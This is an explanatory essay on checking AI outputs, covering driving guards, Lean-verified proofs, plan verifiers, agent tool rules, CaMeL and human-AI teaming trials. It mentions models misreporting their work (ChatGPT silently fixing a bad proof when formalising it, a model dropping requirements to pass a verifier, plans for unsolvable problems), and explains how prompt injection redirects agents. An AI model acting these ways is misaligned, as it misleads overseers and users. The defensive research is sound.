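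Elluswamy also argued that the interface between perception, prediction and planning is ill-defined, according to the copy of his post in *Introduction*, an online commentary on the dispute. If engineers decide in advance what perception may pass to planning, they may leave out something important. The Uber crash supports this argument. The unstable classifications were one cause, but the software lost track of the woman's movement because a design rule discarded her history when her classification changed. A network trained as a whole might have learned to keep that history, though nobody could have checked beforehand that it would.

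The British company Wayve also trains one model for the whole driving task, and argues that this makes it easier to adapt to new cities. In a summary, the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital credits the approach with letting Wayve deploy in hundreds of cities without high-definition maps. Driving in many places is evidence of flexibility, but it doesn't show how often a car would crash with nobody supervising it.

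Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has moved part of the way towards Tesla and Wayve's approach. It once used separate models for tasks such as detecting pedestrians and reading traffic lights. The company now says in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that fewer, larger models work better because data, "rather than brittle human priors", can determine what is relevant. But it uses lidar and radar as well as cameras, relies on detailed maps, and has a separate layer that checks every path the driving model proposes. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety requirements at the scale it operates. Axios notes that the standards Waymo recommends would also protect its lead over newer rivals.

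Waymo describes the checking layer as independent and says it enforces hard limits from physics and traffic law. But the layer is itself based on AI, so it isn't the conventional backup guard that Bloomfield and Rushby would trust. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) also explains that the model that generates the car's paths produces signals for checking them. Waymo doesn't say in either post whether the layer has its own perception. If the layer relies on the driving model's list of objects, it will miss any pedestrian left off that list.

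Mobileye has also kept separate modules while using machine learning in more of them. A contributor to the forum thread *AI in Tesla's FSD/Robottaxi and Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson"* (2025) quotes the company's description of a "compound AI system" that combines end-to-end perception with other parts. The contributor thinks this design lets Mobileye's engineers insert restrictions between the modules, which a single network would not allow.

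An end-to-end driver can still have a guard. Bansal and colleagues added one to a learned end-to-end driver, but they needed access to the driver's intermediate lane estimates, and the driver could not take account of the guard's warnings. A network that exposes only its steering commands would need a guard with its own perception. Sutton's argument concerns which methods perform best as computation grows, so it doesn't settle whether such a guard is worthwhile. A company also has to show that dangerous failures are rare, which better average performance does not establish.

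### Why crash records do not settle the dispute

Waymo has the largest published safety record. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) reports more than 170 million driverless miles up to December 2025. Compared with average human drivers over the same distance in the same cities, Waymo's cars had 82% to 92% fewer crashes of each type measured, which were crashes that set off an airbag, crashes that caused an injury, and crashes that caused a serious injury or death. These are the company's own figures. US regulators also collect crash reports from companies, but working out a crash rate from them requires knowing how many miles the cars drove and on what kinds of road.

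Waymo's figures compare a whole taxi service with human drivers, so even if an independent study confirmed them, they could not show how much of the difference came from the checking layer and how much from lidar, maps, the choice of roads or the rest of the operation. A comparison with Tesla has the same problem, since Tesla's cars differ from Waymo's in sensors and software. Tesla's robotaxi pilot in Austin also began in June 2025 with safety monitors in the cars, as Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* notes, and any crashes they prevented are missing from the record. By early 2026, Tesla said the service was running without a safety driver.

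Crash rates also leave out some harm. San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency responders, often without a collision. A guard that stops a car whenever its local model is uncertain could lower the crash rate but make this problem worse.

To measure what a guard contributes, a company would have to run the same driving model on the same routes with and without the guard, as Lee did with the drone in the simulated forests. Waymo has a simulator that could run this comparison, but neither of its posts reports one.

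## When can ordinary code check what a language model produces?

A program that checks a mathematical proof has the whole proof in the file it reads, whereas a car's guard depends on sensors that may miss a pedestrian. Checking an answer can also be far easier than finding it. Factoring 8,051 by hand takes a while, but confirming that it equals 83 × 97 takes one multiplication.

For tasks like this, a language model can search for an answer and a hand-engineered program can check it. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that it then doesn't matter how the model produced the answer. The model and the checker are also much less likely to fail together, because factors that were hard to find are no harder to multiply than any others.

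### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a *proof assistant*, a programming language for writing mathematics in a form that a computer can check. A person or a language model writes a theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language. A small core program called the *kernel* checks that every step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier results by fixed rules of logic, and Lean rejects the proof if any step doesn't. Authors can mark an unfinished step with the word "sorry" or add their own axioms, but a finished proof must contain neither.

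A model can try as many times as its computing budget allows. Given enough tries, a checker that makes random mistakes will eventually accept a wrong answer, but unless Lean's kernel has a bug, Lean will not accept a proof of a false theorem however many times the model tries.

Without such a checker, experts have to read each proof. In February 2026, OpenAI published a model's attempts at ten research-level problems from a challenge called First Proof. It acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the attempts were hard to verify without expert review. After hearing from experts, the company thought at least five attempts were probably correct, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. Another attempt, which it had been confident about, was wrong.

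By August, OpenAI had a model that could also write the formal proofs. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents ten new results, each with a Lean proof by the model that found it. Writing a proof in Lean still takes substantial work. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Its model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to the company's account in Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*.

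### 722 manuscripts, partly checked

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 42% of the 372 results, or about 156, came with a complete Lean proof.

The model had tried roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, so it claimed a result on about 9% of them. If Lean had checked every claim, the low success rate would hardly matter, because a failed attempt would waste only computing time. Without a Lean proof, an expert has to tell a real proof from a failed one that looks convincing.

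A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that he is concerned about the proofs that Lean has not checked.

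Alex Townsend of Cornell thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-checked manuscripts first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). That order would also have made better use of experts' time, because they can trust a Lean-checked result after reading only the formal statement and the definitions it uses, which may take a page or two, while the other manuscripts require them to read the whole proof.

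### Does the formal statement match the intended one?

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't check that the statement matches what its author meant. For example, the claim that *a* − *b* is never negative is false for ordinary numbers, since 3 − 5 = −2. But if *a* and *b* are declared as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), Lean's subtraction stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0 and the claim is true. Lean will accept a proof of it, and a careless reader may think Lean has confirmed the false claim about ordinary numbers. Lean will also accept a theorem whose conditions contradict each other, as in "for every number above 5 and below 3", but such a theorem is empty because any conclusion follows from those conditions.

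Leech and colleagues noted on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that OpenAI's formal statements matched the original problems. The statements may still be correct, but if one doesn't match its original problem, a Lean proof of it doesn't solve that problem.

A formal proof can also fail to match the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a bad proof of a true theorem, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The bad proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, where the original expression equals 1. They asked for the same argument in Lean. ChatGPT returned a proof with the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted it. Anyone who took that acceptance as a check on the written proof would have been misled.

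Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. One estimate in the written paper requires control over four more derivatives of a function than it delivers. The closest theorem in the Lean code requires five more, so it proves a weaker claim by a slightly different route. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

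Readers who only want to know whether the theorem is true can rely on the Lean proof once they have checked the statement. But Lean never checked the four-derivative estimate, so readers who want to reuse that estimate can't rely on the Lean proof for it.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can solve the translation problem in general. They prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will eventually stop, which no computer can solve in every case. The result covers all possible texts, so it doesn't rule out a mathematician checking one particular statement, but it suggests that people will have to keep doing these checks.

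On the formalization leaderboard run by Lean, new problems are carefully reviewed before they enter the benchmark, and software automatically verifies the submitted solutions.

Even a correct statement with a correct proof may have faults that Lean can't detect. According to Scientific American, experts complained that two of the most exciting August results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Lean also can't check whether a theorem is interesting. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of the October manuscripts and thought only seven were notable.

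### Plans: the model proposes and the code objects

Code can also check a plan, if someone has specified exactly what each action requires and changes. For example, a robot that stacks blocks can pick up a block only if its hand is empty and nothing is on top of the block. A hand-engineered *plan verifier* starts from the initial arrangement and simulates the actions in order, checking that each action's requirements hold. At the end, it checks that the blocks are where the user wanted them.

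A verifier can also help the model improve the plan. If the first step is to pick up block A while block B is on top of it, the verifier can report that error, and the model can use the message to try again. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) call this arrangement *LLM-Modulo* in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*. In their block-stacking tests, GPT-4 solved about a third of the problems in a single try and 82% with up to 15 rounds of feedback. On a package-delivery task, it solved 70% with feedback.

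Any plan the verifier passes will work if the description of the actions is right, but the model may never find such a plan. When the researchers disguised the block problems with misleading names for the actions and conditions, GPT-4 solved only about 10% of them, even with feedback. The problems had the same structure and the verifier was just as good, but the model could not use the corrections well enough.

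Newer models need the loop less. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of ordinary block problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones without a verifier. But when given block problems that had no solution, it wrote a full plan for 54% of them. A verifier would have rejected every one of those plans. Models have improved a great deal since 2024, but a check that takes so little computation is worth keeping even if it rarely finds an error.

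Outside puzzles, engineers often use a simulator as the verifier. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sets up simulations of airflow around aircraft. Learned models propose the settings, written rules check them against hard limits, and established physics software makes the final check. The share of simulations that reached a stable answer on unfamiliar aircraft shapes rose from under 1% to 74%. These are the company's own figures, and the 74% reflects the whole workflow. When the team removed the rules, a measure of how well the simulation captured the thin layer of air next to the aircraft's surface fell by 13 percentage points.

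A simulator is reliable only for the kinds of design its developers had in mind. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an aeroplane whose left and right sides differ, which an aerodynamic simulator might not handle. For strategies in games or in the real world, they see no reliable method of analysis, and the only automated check may be another learned model.

### Programs: what passing the tests means

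Computer code is easy to run, so people usually check it with tests. Unlike a proof, which covers every input, a test covers only one. A program that fails on one input in a thousand has about an 82% chance of passing 200 random tests (0.999²⁰⁰). Faulty missile-launch programs written by coding agents could pass their acceptance tests in this way. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 random tests without a failure, and the test inputs must resemble those that occur in use.

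Engineers can go further and prove that a program meets a formal specification. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a loop in which a language model translates written requirements into a formal version, a verification tool reports errors in it, and the model tries again until the tool reports none. The result may still not match what people intended. A formal version can be consistent and complete and still leave out the most important requirement, which the model may have dropped to pass the tool's checks.

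Some decisions have no exact specification, but code can still check related properties. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a system for loan decisions could repeat each decision with the applicant's race or gender changed and compare the answers. It could also produce an explanation such as "we would have approved the loan if your income were $5,000 higher", which code can compare with the lender's policy. They regard the first check as weak evidence and warn that people can manipulate such explanations. Both checks may pass even if the policy itself is unfair.

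### Agents that act through tools

An *agent* is a language model that acts through software tools, for example by searching files, sending email or making payments. The model requests each action in a structured form that specifies the tool and its inputs. Ordinary code can inspect the request before the tool runs.

Suppose a pharmacy uses an agent to reorder stock:

| Rule | What the code can check | What it leaves open |
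|---|---|---|
| Permission | The supplier is on the approved list | Whether the pharmacy needs the order |
| Spending limit | Today's total is below the maximum | Whether the money is well spent |
| Data flow | Patient records go only to people allowed to see them | Whether the message is accurate |
| Input format | The quantity is a whole number of boxes | Whether it is the right quantity |

The spending rule should cover the day's total, because a $500 limit on each order would still allow twenty orders of $499.

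The questions in the last column depend on intent and relevance, which nobody has defined exactly. Tone also lacks an exact definition, so a rule that rejects emails containing swear words can still let through a polite insult. A designer can use a second language model to judge these things, but it may make the same errors as the first.

Designers have also tried to make rules easier to write. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) mentions AgentSpec and GuardAgent. AgentSpec is a language for stating when a rule applies and what to do if an agent breaks it. GuardAgent turns plain-English requests into checks that a computer can run, but someone still has to confirm that each check does what the requester intended, just as a mathematician has to read the Lean statement.

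### CaMeL: tracking where data came from

An agent that reads email or web pages may encounter instructions to do something its user never asked for. This is called *prompt injection*, and it works because a language model receives the user's instructions and the contents of the email or page as the same kind of input. Training can make a model resist, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues designed a defence called CaMeL that separates the two kinds of text (*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, 2025). Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name.

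1. One language model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program: find the notes, extract the address and the document's name, fetch the document and send it.
2. A second language model reads the notes and extracts the two items. It can't use any tools.
3. Ordinary code runs the program and keeps a record of where each piece of data came from and who may see it.
4. Before each action, the code compares this record with written security policies. It might refuse, for instance, to send a confidential document to an address that has no right to it.

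An instruction hidden in the notes can't add a step, because the program was complete before any model read them. It could still make the second model return a wrong address. The fourth step can catch that if the policy covers the case.

On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents that handle untrusted data, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee, while the same kind of agent without the defence completed 84%. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many *tokens*, the pieces of text that model providers charge for.

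It could not complete some tasks because their steps depend on text that the first model isn't allowed to see. For example, nobody can write the program for "Do what the email from my manager asks" without reading the email. The guarantee also covers only actions and the movement of data, so a web page can still cause the second model to give the user a false summary. Somebody also has to write the policies. Strict policies will often require the user's approval, which helps only if the user reads the request.

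Losing one task in twelve seems acceptable for a company whose agent can send money or confidential files. It would not be worthwhile for an agent that only summarises public news, because the main danger there is a false summary, which CaMeL does nothing to prevent.

Rules like these also have to cover every way an agent can act. In several incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026, engineered containment failed because somebody had misconfigured it or left a gap.

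### ADMITBench: checking advice to a plant operator

A language model that only advises chemical plant operators, without touching any controls, may diagnose a problem correctly and still give dangerous advice. In an example from Misra and colleagues, a model correctly recognises that a reactor has lost cooling but recommends an action that breaks a procedure or relies on a suspect flow meter. ADMITBench therefore scores the proposed action separately from the diagnosis.

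The model's answer goes into a structured record, and ordinary code checks five things: whether the record is complete, whether the evidence is valid and current, whether the advice addresses the hazard, whether the procedures and the model's level of authority permit the action, and whether the physical consequences are acceptable over a fixed period. A model with the lowest authority may explain and recommend further checks, but may not instruct anyone to change the plant's settings. Its authority can shrink during an emergency, for example if a sensor becomes unreliable, but it can't grow just because the model's answer describes stronger action as necessary.

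An action that fails any check gets no score. Those that pass all five receive

0.15*s*₁ + 0.15*s*₂ + 0.20*s*₃ + 0.30*s*₄ + 0.20*s*₅,

where the terms, each from 0 to 1, measure the quality of the evidence, the understanding of the hazard, how well the action fits the rules, its physical consequences and its usefulness. If the code used this formula alone, a forbidden action with *s*₃ = 0 and full marks elsewhere would score 0.80 and might beat a permitted one. Refusing to score it prevents good marks for explanation from making up for a broken safety rule. "Wait", "verify" and "ask someone senior" count as proper actions, so a model doesn't lose by being cautious when the evidence is poor.

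So far ADMITBench is a proposal with two worked examples, a reactor and a distillation column, both written by the same team. Misra and colleagues report no results for any language model and say that a pass does not certify anything as safe. Engineers wrote the plant's rules, so a missing procedure or a wrong limit will produce a wrong verdict every time.

The reliability of a check also depends on where the code gets its facts. A plant rule that relied on the model's report that a sensor was working would be as weak as a dose limit applied to a dose the model had misread. Misra and colleagues want trust in evidence to depend on its source, such as a known plant channel, and never on the model's description of it.

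### A test for any proposed check

Before relying on code to check a model's output, a designer can ask whether the property being checked is stated exactly, whether the code can observe it, and whether it covers the harm the designer wants to prevent.

Suppose a pharmacy wants to check the messages that a model writes to patients. Ordinary code can't check whether a message is clear and kind, because nobody can write that as an exact rule. It can check whether the dose in the message matches the prescription, as long as it reads the prescribed dose from the prescription record and not from the model's summary of that record. This check would catch a wrong dose, but not a message that gives the right dose and then tells the patient to stop taking another medicine.

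The pharmacy would do better to change the task than to add a rule about other medicines and then another for each new problem. If the code builds every medical sentence from the prescription record, as MEDIC's code does for directions, and the model may only choose among approved greetings, the model cannot give medical advice. The messages will be less personal, and patients with unusual questions will have to call the pharmacist.

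## Do people and AI decide better together than apart?

Ordinary code can't decide whether a shadow on a scan is a cancer or whether a hotel review is fake. For decisions like these, designers often show the AI's answer to a person, who makes the final choice. Unlike a router, which uses only one of the two answers, the person can combine them, so in principle the person and the AI together should do at least as well as the better of the two alone.

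### What 106 experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and people with AI on the same task. Many had several conditions, which gave 370 results in all. Some measured accuracy and others error or quality, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to *Hedges' g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely the scores vary). If people average 70 points on a test with a standard deviation of 10, a *g* of 0.64 means a second group averages 76.4.

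People with AI did better than people alone, with an average *g* of 0.64. But they did worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better, with an average *g* of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On the same test, that would be a loss of 2.3 points. On average, the experimenters would have had better results by finding out which was better at the task and using only that one.

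The result depended heavily on which was better. When people outperformed the AI, the pair beat both of them (*g* = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, the pair did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One team's results show both patterns, with the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was equally accurate on each task:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
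| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. On the hotel reviews, people did barely better than chance, so those who overruled the AI were mostly guessing. On the birds, the person and the AI would both be wrong in about 5% of cases if their errors were independent (0.19 × 0.27), so someone who always picked the right answer when either had it would be right about 95% of the time. The participants came fairly close to that rate.

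A weaker AI can therefore usefully advise a better person, but a weaker person with the final say tends to make a better AI's answers worse. The experiments provide little evidence about other ways to share the work, because in more than 95% of the systems the AI advised and the person decided. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. Their average gain was 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether this works.

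The kind of task mattered too. Pairs lost accuracy when they chose from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27) and seemed to gain when they created something, such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19). The average for creative tasks came from only 34 results and was not clearly different from zero, although it was clearly higher than the average for choices.

All the experiments were published by June 2023, so none of them used a current model. If AI now outperforms people on more tasks, there are more tasks on which a person working with AI would do worse than the AI alone, unless people have also become better at using it. The results varied far more than chance would explain, so the average is a poor guide to any particular system.

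### Could people learn to use the advice better?

Most participants had little chance to find out when the AI was wrong. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reexamined the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues had used. In a typical study, people worked through about 30 cases in one session, with no practice, and never learned the right answers. Only 10 of the 74 papers had a condition in which people were given the correct answer after each case.

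With this feedback, pairs did slightly better than their better member did alone (*g* = 0.12), and without it they did slightly worse (*g* = −0.17). The interval for the difference just includes zero, so this is only tentative evidence that feedback helps.

The contrast was larger when the AI also explained its answers. With explanations but no feedback, *g* was −0.31. With both, it was 0.30, though this estimate comes from only 24 results and its interval also includes zero. The contrast was probably larger because an explanation can sound convincing whether or not the answer is right, and people need feedback to learn which explanations to believe. Vaccaro and colleagues had found no overall benefit from explanations, perhaps because most of the experiments that offered them gave no feedback.

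None of the studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the studies with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. In three studies, Berger and colleagues could also follow people's choices case by case, and there participants learned to side with a better AI only when they had informative signals to go by.

Employers may find this remedy hard to apply. An experimenter can show the right answer at once, but a radiologist who misses a small cancer on a mammogram may not find out for a year or more.

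### Counting the same evidence twice

Even people who know exactly how accurate an AI is can combine its advice badly with their own judgment. Amin and colleagues give an example in which one patient in 1,000 has a disease. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. When the doctor flags a patient, the chance of disease is only 6.5%, because healthy patients are far more common. If the AI also flags the patient, and its evidence is independent of the doctor's, the chance rises to 83%.

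Suppose the doctor and the AI both react to the same shadow on an X-ray, so they always flag the same patients. The AI's flag then adds no information, and the chance of disease is still 6.5%. A doctor who takes the flag for an independent second opinion will believe the chance is 83%. Economists call this mistake *correlation neglect*. The San Francisco nurse who relied on the barcode scan was in a similar position.

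Amin and colleagues turn this idea into a general model. A person and an AI each estimate some quantity from a collection of small clues, all equally informative. Let *λ* be the information overlap, here the share of the AI's clues that the person also has. Let *p* be the amount of information available before anyone looks at the case, *h* the amount in the person's clues and *a* the amount in the AI's. (Statisticians call these amounts precisions; each is one divided by a variance.) The average squared error is

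- 1/(*p* + *h*) for the person alone,
- 1/(*p* + *a*) for the AI alone,
- 1/*T* + 2*λa*/*T*² for a person who has the AI's advice and treats it as independent, where *T* = *p* + *h* + *a*.

The term 1/*T* is the error the person would have if the two sets of clues really were separate. The other term is the extra error from overlap, which arises partly because shared clues bring no new information and partly because the person counts them twice.

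Suppose all three amounts are 1, so the person and the AI are equally good and each has an error of 0.50. With the AI's advice, the person's error falls to 0.39 if the overlap is 25%, but only to 0.47 if it is 60%. At 90% it rises to 0.53, worse than either alone, because the person doesn't allow for the overlap correctly. A person who did would have an error of 0.49.

What happens as the AI improves also depends on the overlap. If *p* and *h* are both 1, Amin and colleagues' formulas give these ranges for *a*, the AI's information as a multiple of the person's:

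| Overlap | Person alone does best | Person with AI does best | AI alone does best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (25%) | Never | Up to 2.6 | Above 2.6 |
| Medium (60%) | Below 0.4 | 0.4 to 1.2 | Above 1.2 |
| High (90%) | Below 1 | Never | Above 1 |

When the overlap is below one half, even a weak AI helps, because it adds more than it repeats. Above one half, a weak AI does harm, and a designer should withhold its advice until it improves. Above

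1/2 + *h*/(2(*p* + *h*)),

which is 75% in this example, the pair is never the best choice, and the designer should use whichever of the two is better.

In every row, a strong enough AI does best alone, because the person gives full weight to her own clues even when the AI's estimate already reflects many of them. If she allowed for the overlap correctly, the pair would never do worse than the AI. Amin and colleagues conclude that improving AI will eventually make the person's final say harmful unless people learn to use the advice better. They also show that an AI that improves by drawing more clues from the same pool keeps roughly the same overlap. To reduce the overlap, developers would have to give the AI new kinds of information or train it to predict what people miss instead of what they already know.

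The model is one possible explanation for the losses that Vaccaro and colleagues found when the AI was stronger. It is only a theory, and it assumes people judge everything correctly except the overlap.

### Do people really make this mistake?

Amin and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues as evidence that experts neglect correlation. Professional radiologists assessed X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and an expert panel supplied the correct diagnoses. In some circumstances, the predictions made diagnoses worse, which Amin and colleagues attribute to the radiologists combining the AI's information with their own imperfectly. Worse diagnoses do not by themselves prove double counting, since the radiologists could also have done worse by following wrong predictions too readily.

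The same research group later tried to measure the two kinds of mistake separately in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). They used data from ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning. The workers first answered alone, then saw a response from GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b and gave a final answer.

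| Model | Model alone | Worker with model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.4% | 85.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 78.7% | 79.5% |

The workers were right 61% of the time on their own, so both models helped them a lot. But workers with GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o alone, which matches the pattern in the older experiments. Workers with Llama did about as well as Llama alone.

Double counting can't explain much of the shortfall with GPT-4o, because the overlap was small. Kong and colleagues estimate it at 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. The workers' main mistake was to trust the models too little, giving the AI's evidence only a little over a quarter of the weight it deserved. They didn't ignore the overlap completely, but how much of it they allowed for can't be determined from the data.

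When a worker and GPT-4o disagreed, the worker ended up with GPT-4o's answer about 70% of the time. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that picked whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the worker's confidence and the model's record on that question. It chose GPT-4o's answer 92% of the time and raised accuracy to 87.7%, slightly below GPT-4o alone. With Llama, the rule was 1.4 points less accurate than the workers. Kong and colleagues think this is because the workers could read Llama's reasoning and find mistakes in it, while the rule used only two numbers. Telling people to trust AI more would therefore have helped only with the stronger model.

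Distrust can even be useful when the overlap is high, because someone who gives the advice little weight also gives the repeated evidence little weight. By Kong and colleagues' formula, even if people as sceptical as these workers ignored the overlap completely, a weak AI would harm them only if it shared more than about 86% of its evidence with them.

Professionals can also fail to benefit from a model that outperforms them. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which physicians diagnosed written cases. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it 74%, and GPT-4 alone 92%. The trial does not show how the physicians would do with real patients, whose histories they would have to take themselves.

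A person gains less from advice when the adviser tends to be wrong in the same direction as they are. Byun and Wilder (2026) prove in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* that a forecaster who doesn't know how good an AI is can still be sure of gaining from it if the AI is at least slightly informative and its errors are unrelated or opposite to the forecaster's. When their errors tend to go the same way, the AI has to be more accurate, or the forecaster less so, for a gain to be certain.

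They then compared people's forecasts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. On a set of general forecasting questions, the correlation between human and model errors was 0.96, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly together. For forecasts of the results of social-science experiments, it was 0.22. Some correlation is unavoidable, since an event that surprises one forecaster usually surprises the other.

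Asking the model to argue against the obvious view lowered the correlations to 0.50 and −0.34. Even so, cautiously combining the human and model forecasts reduced the error by less than 1% on the general questions and about 6% on the experiments, compared with the best use of the human forecasts alone. Byun and Wilder used stored forecasts, so they could measure how much the model could have added but not how people would have used its advice.

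### Four ways to read a mammogram

Doctors seem to gain more when the AI points to something they can inspect. Sánchez describes a trial in which software marked possible growths during colonoscopies, and doctors found a precancerous growth in 55% of patients, up from 40%. A doctor can look at a marked spot and judge it straight away, which may be easier than deciding whether a model's diagnosis of a whole case is right.

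The largest studies of this kind of help come from breast-cancer screening. In most European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. In Germany, if either finds something suspicious, they meet with a senior colleague to decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. Researchers have tried adding AI to this process in several ways.

In MASAI, a Swedish trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their scans read either by two radiologists, as usual, or with the help of AI. The AI sorted the scans for reading by one or two radiologists and helped them detect cancers. According to Sánchez, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.0 without it, and the reading workload fell by 44%.

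An important check is the rate of *interval cancers*, which are found between screening rounds after a scan that seemed clear. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with the AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The difference could be due to chance, but screening with the AI met the trial's standard for being no worse. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2. Because women were assigned at random, both groups should have had roughly the same number of cancers. Apart from chance, the remaining 1.2 must be cancers that the usual reading would have found at a later screening or that would never have caused trouble. Finding the first kind early may save lives, but finding the second kind, called *overdiagnosis*, leads to needless treatment. The trial measured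 neither deaths nor overdiagnosis, so it can't yet show how much women benefited.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes Germany's PRAIM study, in which software tags a scan as "normal" if it rates the scan as very unlikely to show cancer. The radiologist reads each scan without help, and if she clears one that the software rates as highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert marks the area and prompts her to look again.

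The safety net checks scans that a radiologist has just cleared. Among about 261,000 women screened with the software in the study, radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their minds after 1,077. These second looks led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one for every 11 alerts. Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers, though the other reader might have found some of them. Nobody yet knows how many cancers were among the scans whose alerts radiologists rejected.

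In PRAIM, radiologists chose scan by scan whether to use the AI software, so the trial was not randomised. Some used it to read the scans it had tagged "normal" and then switched to their old software for the rest, partly because that had a better zoom. The AI group therefore had more women who were unlikely to have cancer. The unadjusted rates were 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without. After Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for the pair of radiologists and the AI's tag, the rates were 6.7 and 5.7.

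So most of the reported gain comes from the adjustment. The adjustment is reasonable, since the bias was clearly in that direction, and the result hardly changed when the researchers also allowed for age and breast density. But no adjustment can account for unrecorded reasons for choosing the software. At least one of the researchers was affiliated with Vara, which makes the software. Of the one extra cancer per 1,000 women, 0.6 was an early form confined to the milk ducts that may never spread, so overdiagnosis is a concern here too.

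In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, the AI replaced one of the two radiologists. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) reports that one radiologist and the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did, with an interval from 0% to 9%. Each woman's scans were read both ways, so differences between groups of women can't explain the result.

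AI can also be an independent third reader. In a study by Ng and colleagues, summarised by Eisemann and colleagues, the AI could send scans for a further decision after the usual readings. This found extra cancers, most of them aggressive. An AI in this role can add to what the two radiologists find, but it can't reduce the number of scans they read, and each false alarm adds a scan for someone to review.

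| What the AI does | Study | Cancers found, compared with two radiologists | First readings by radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts scans for one or two readers and supports them | MASAI | 29% more | 44% fewer |
| Tags normal scans and questions some all-clears | PRAIM | 18% more, after adjustment | Unchanged |
| Replaces one radiologist | ScreenTrustCAD | 4% more | Half as many |
| Reads as well as two radiologists | Ng and colleagues | More | Unchanged |

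The studies used different software, thresholds and groups of women, so the rows are not a ranking. Ciurescu and colleagues advise against relying on an average across such designs. They also point out that the non-randomised studies report a larger and more precise average gain than the trials, as one would expect if hidden differences between the groups had inflated it. Of the studies in the table, only MASAI randomly assigned women, so it is the best evidence that AI caused a gain.

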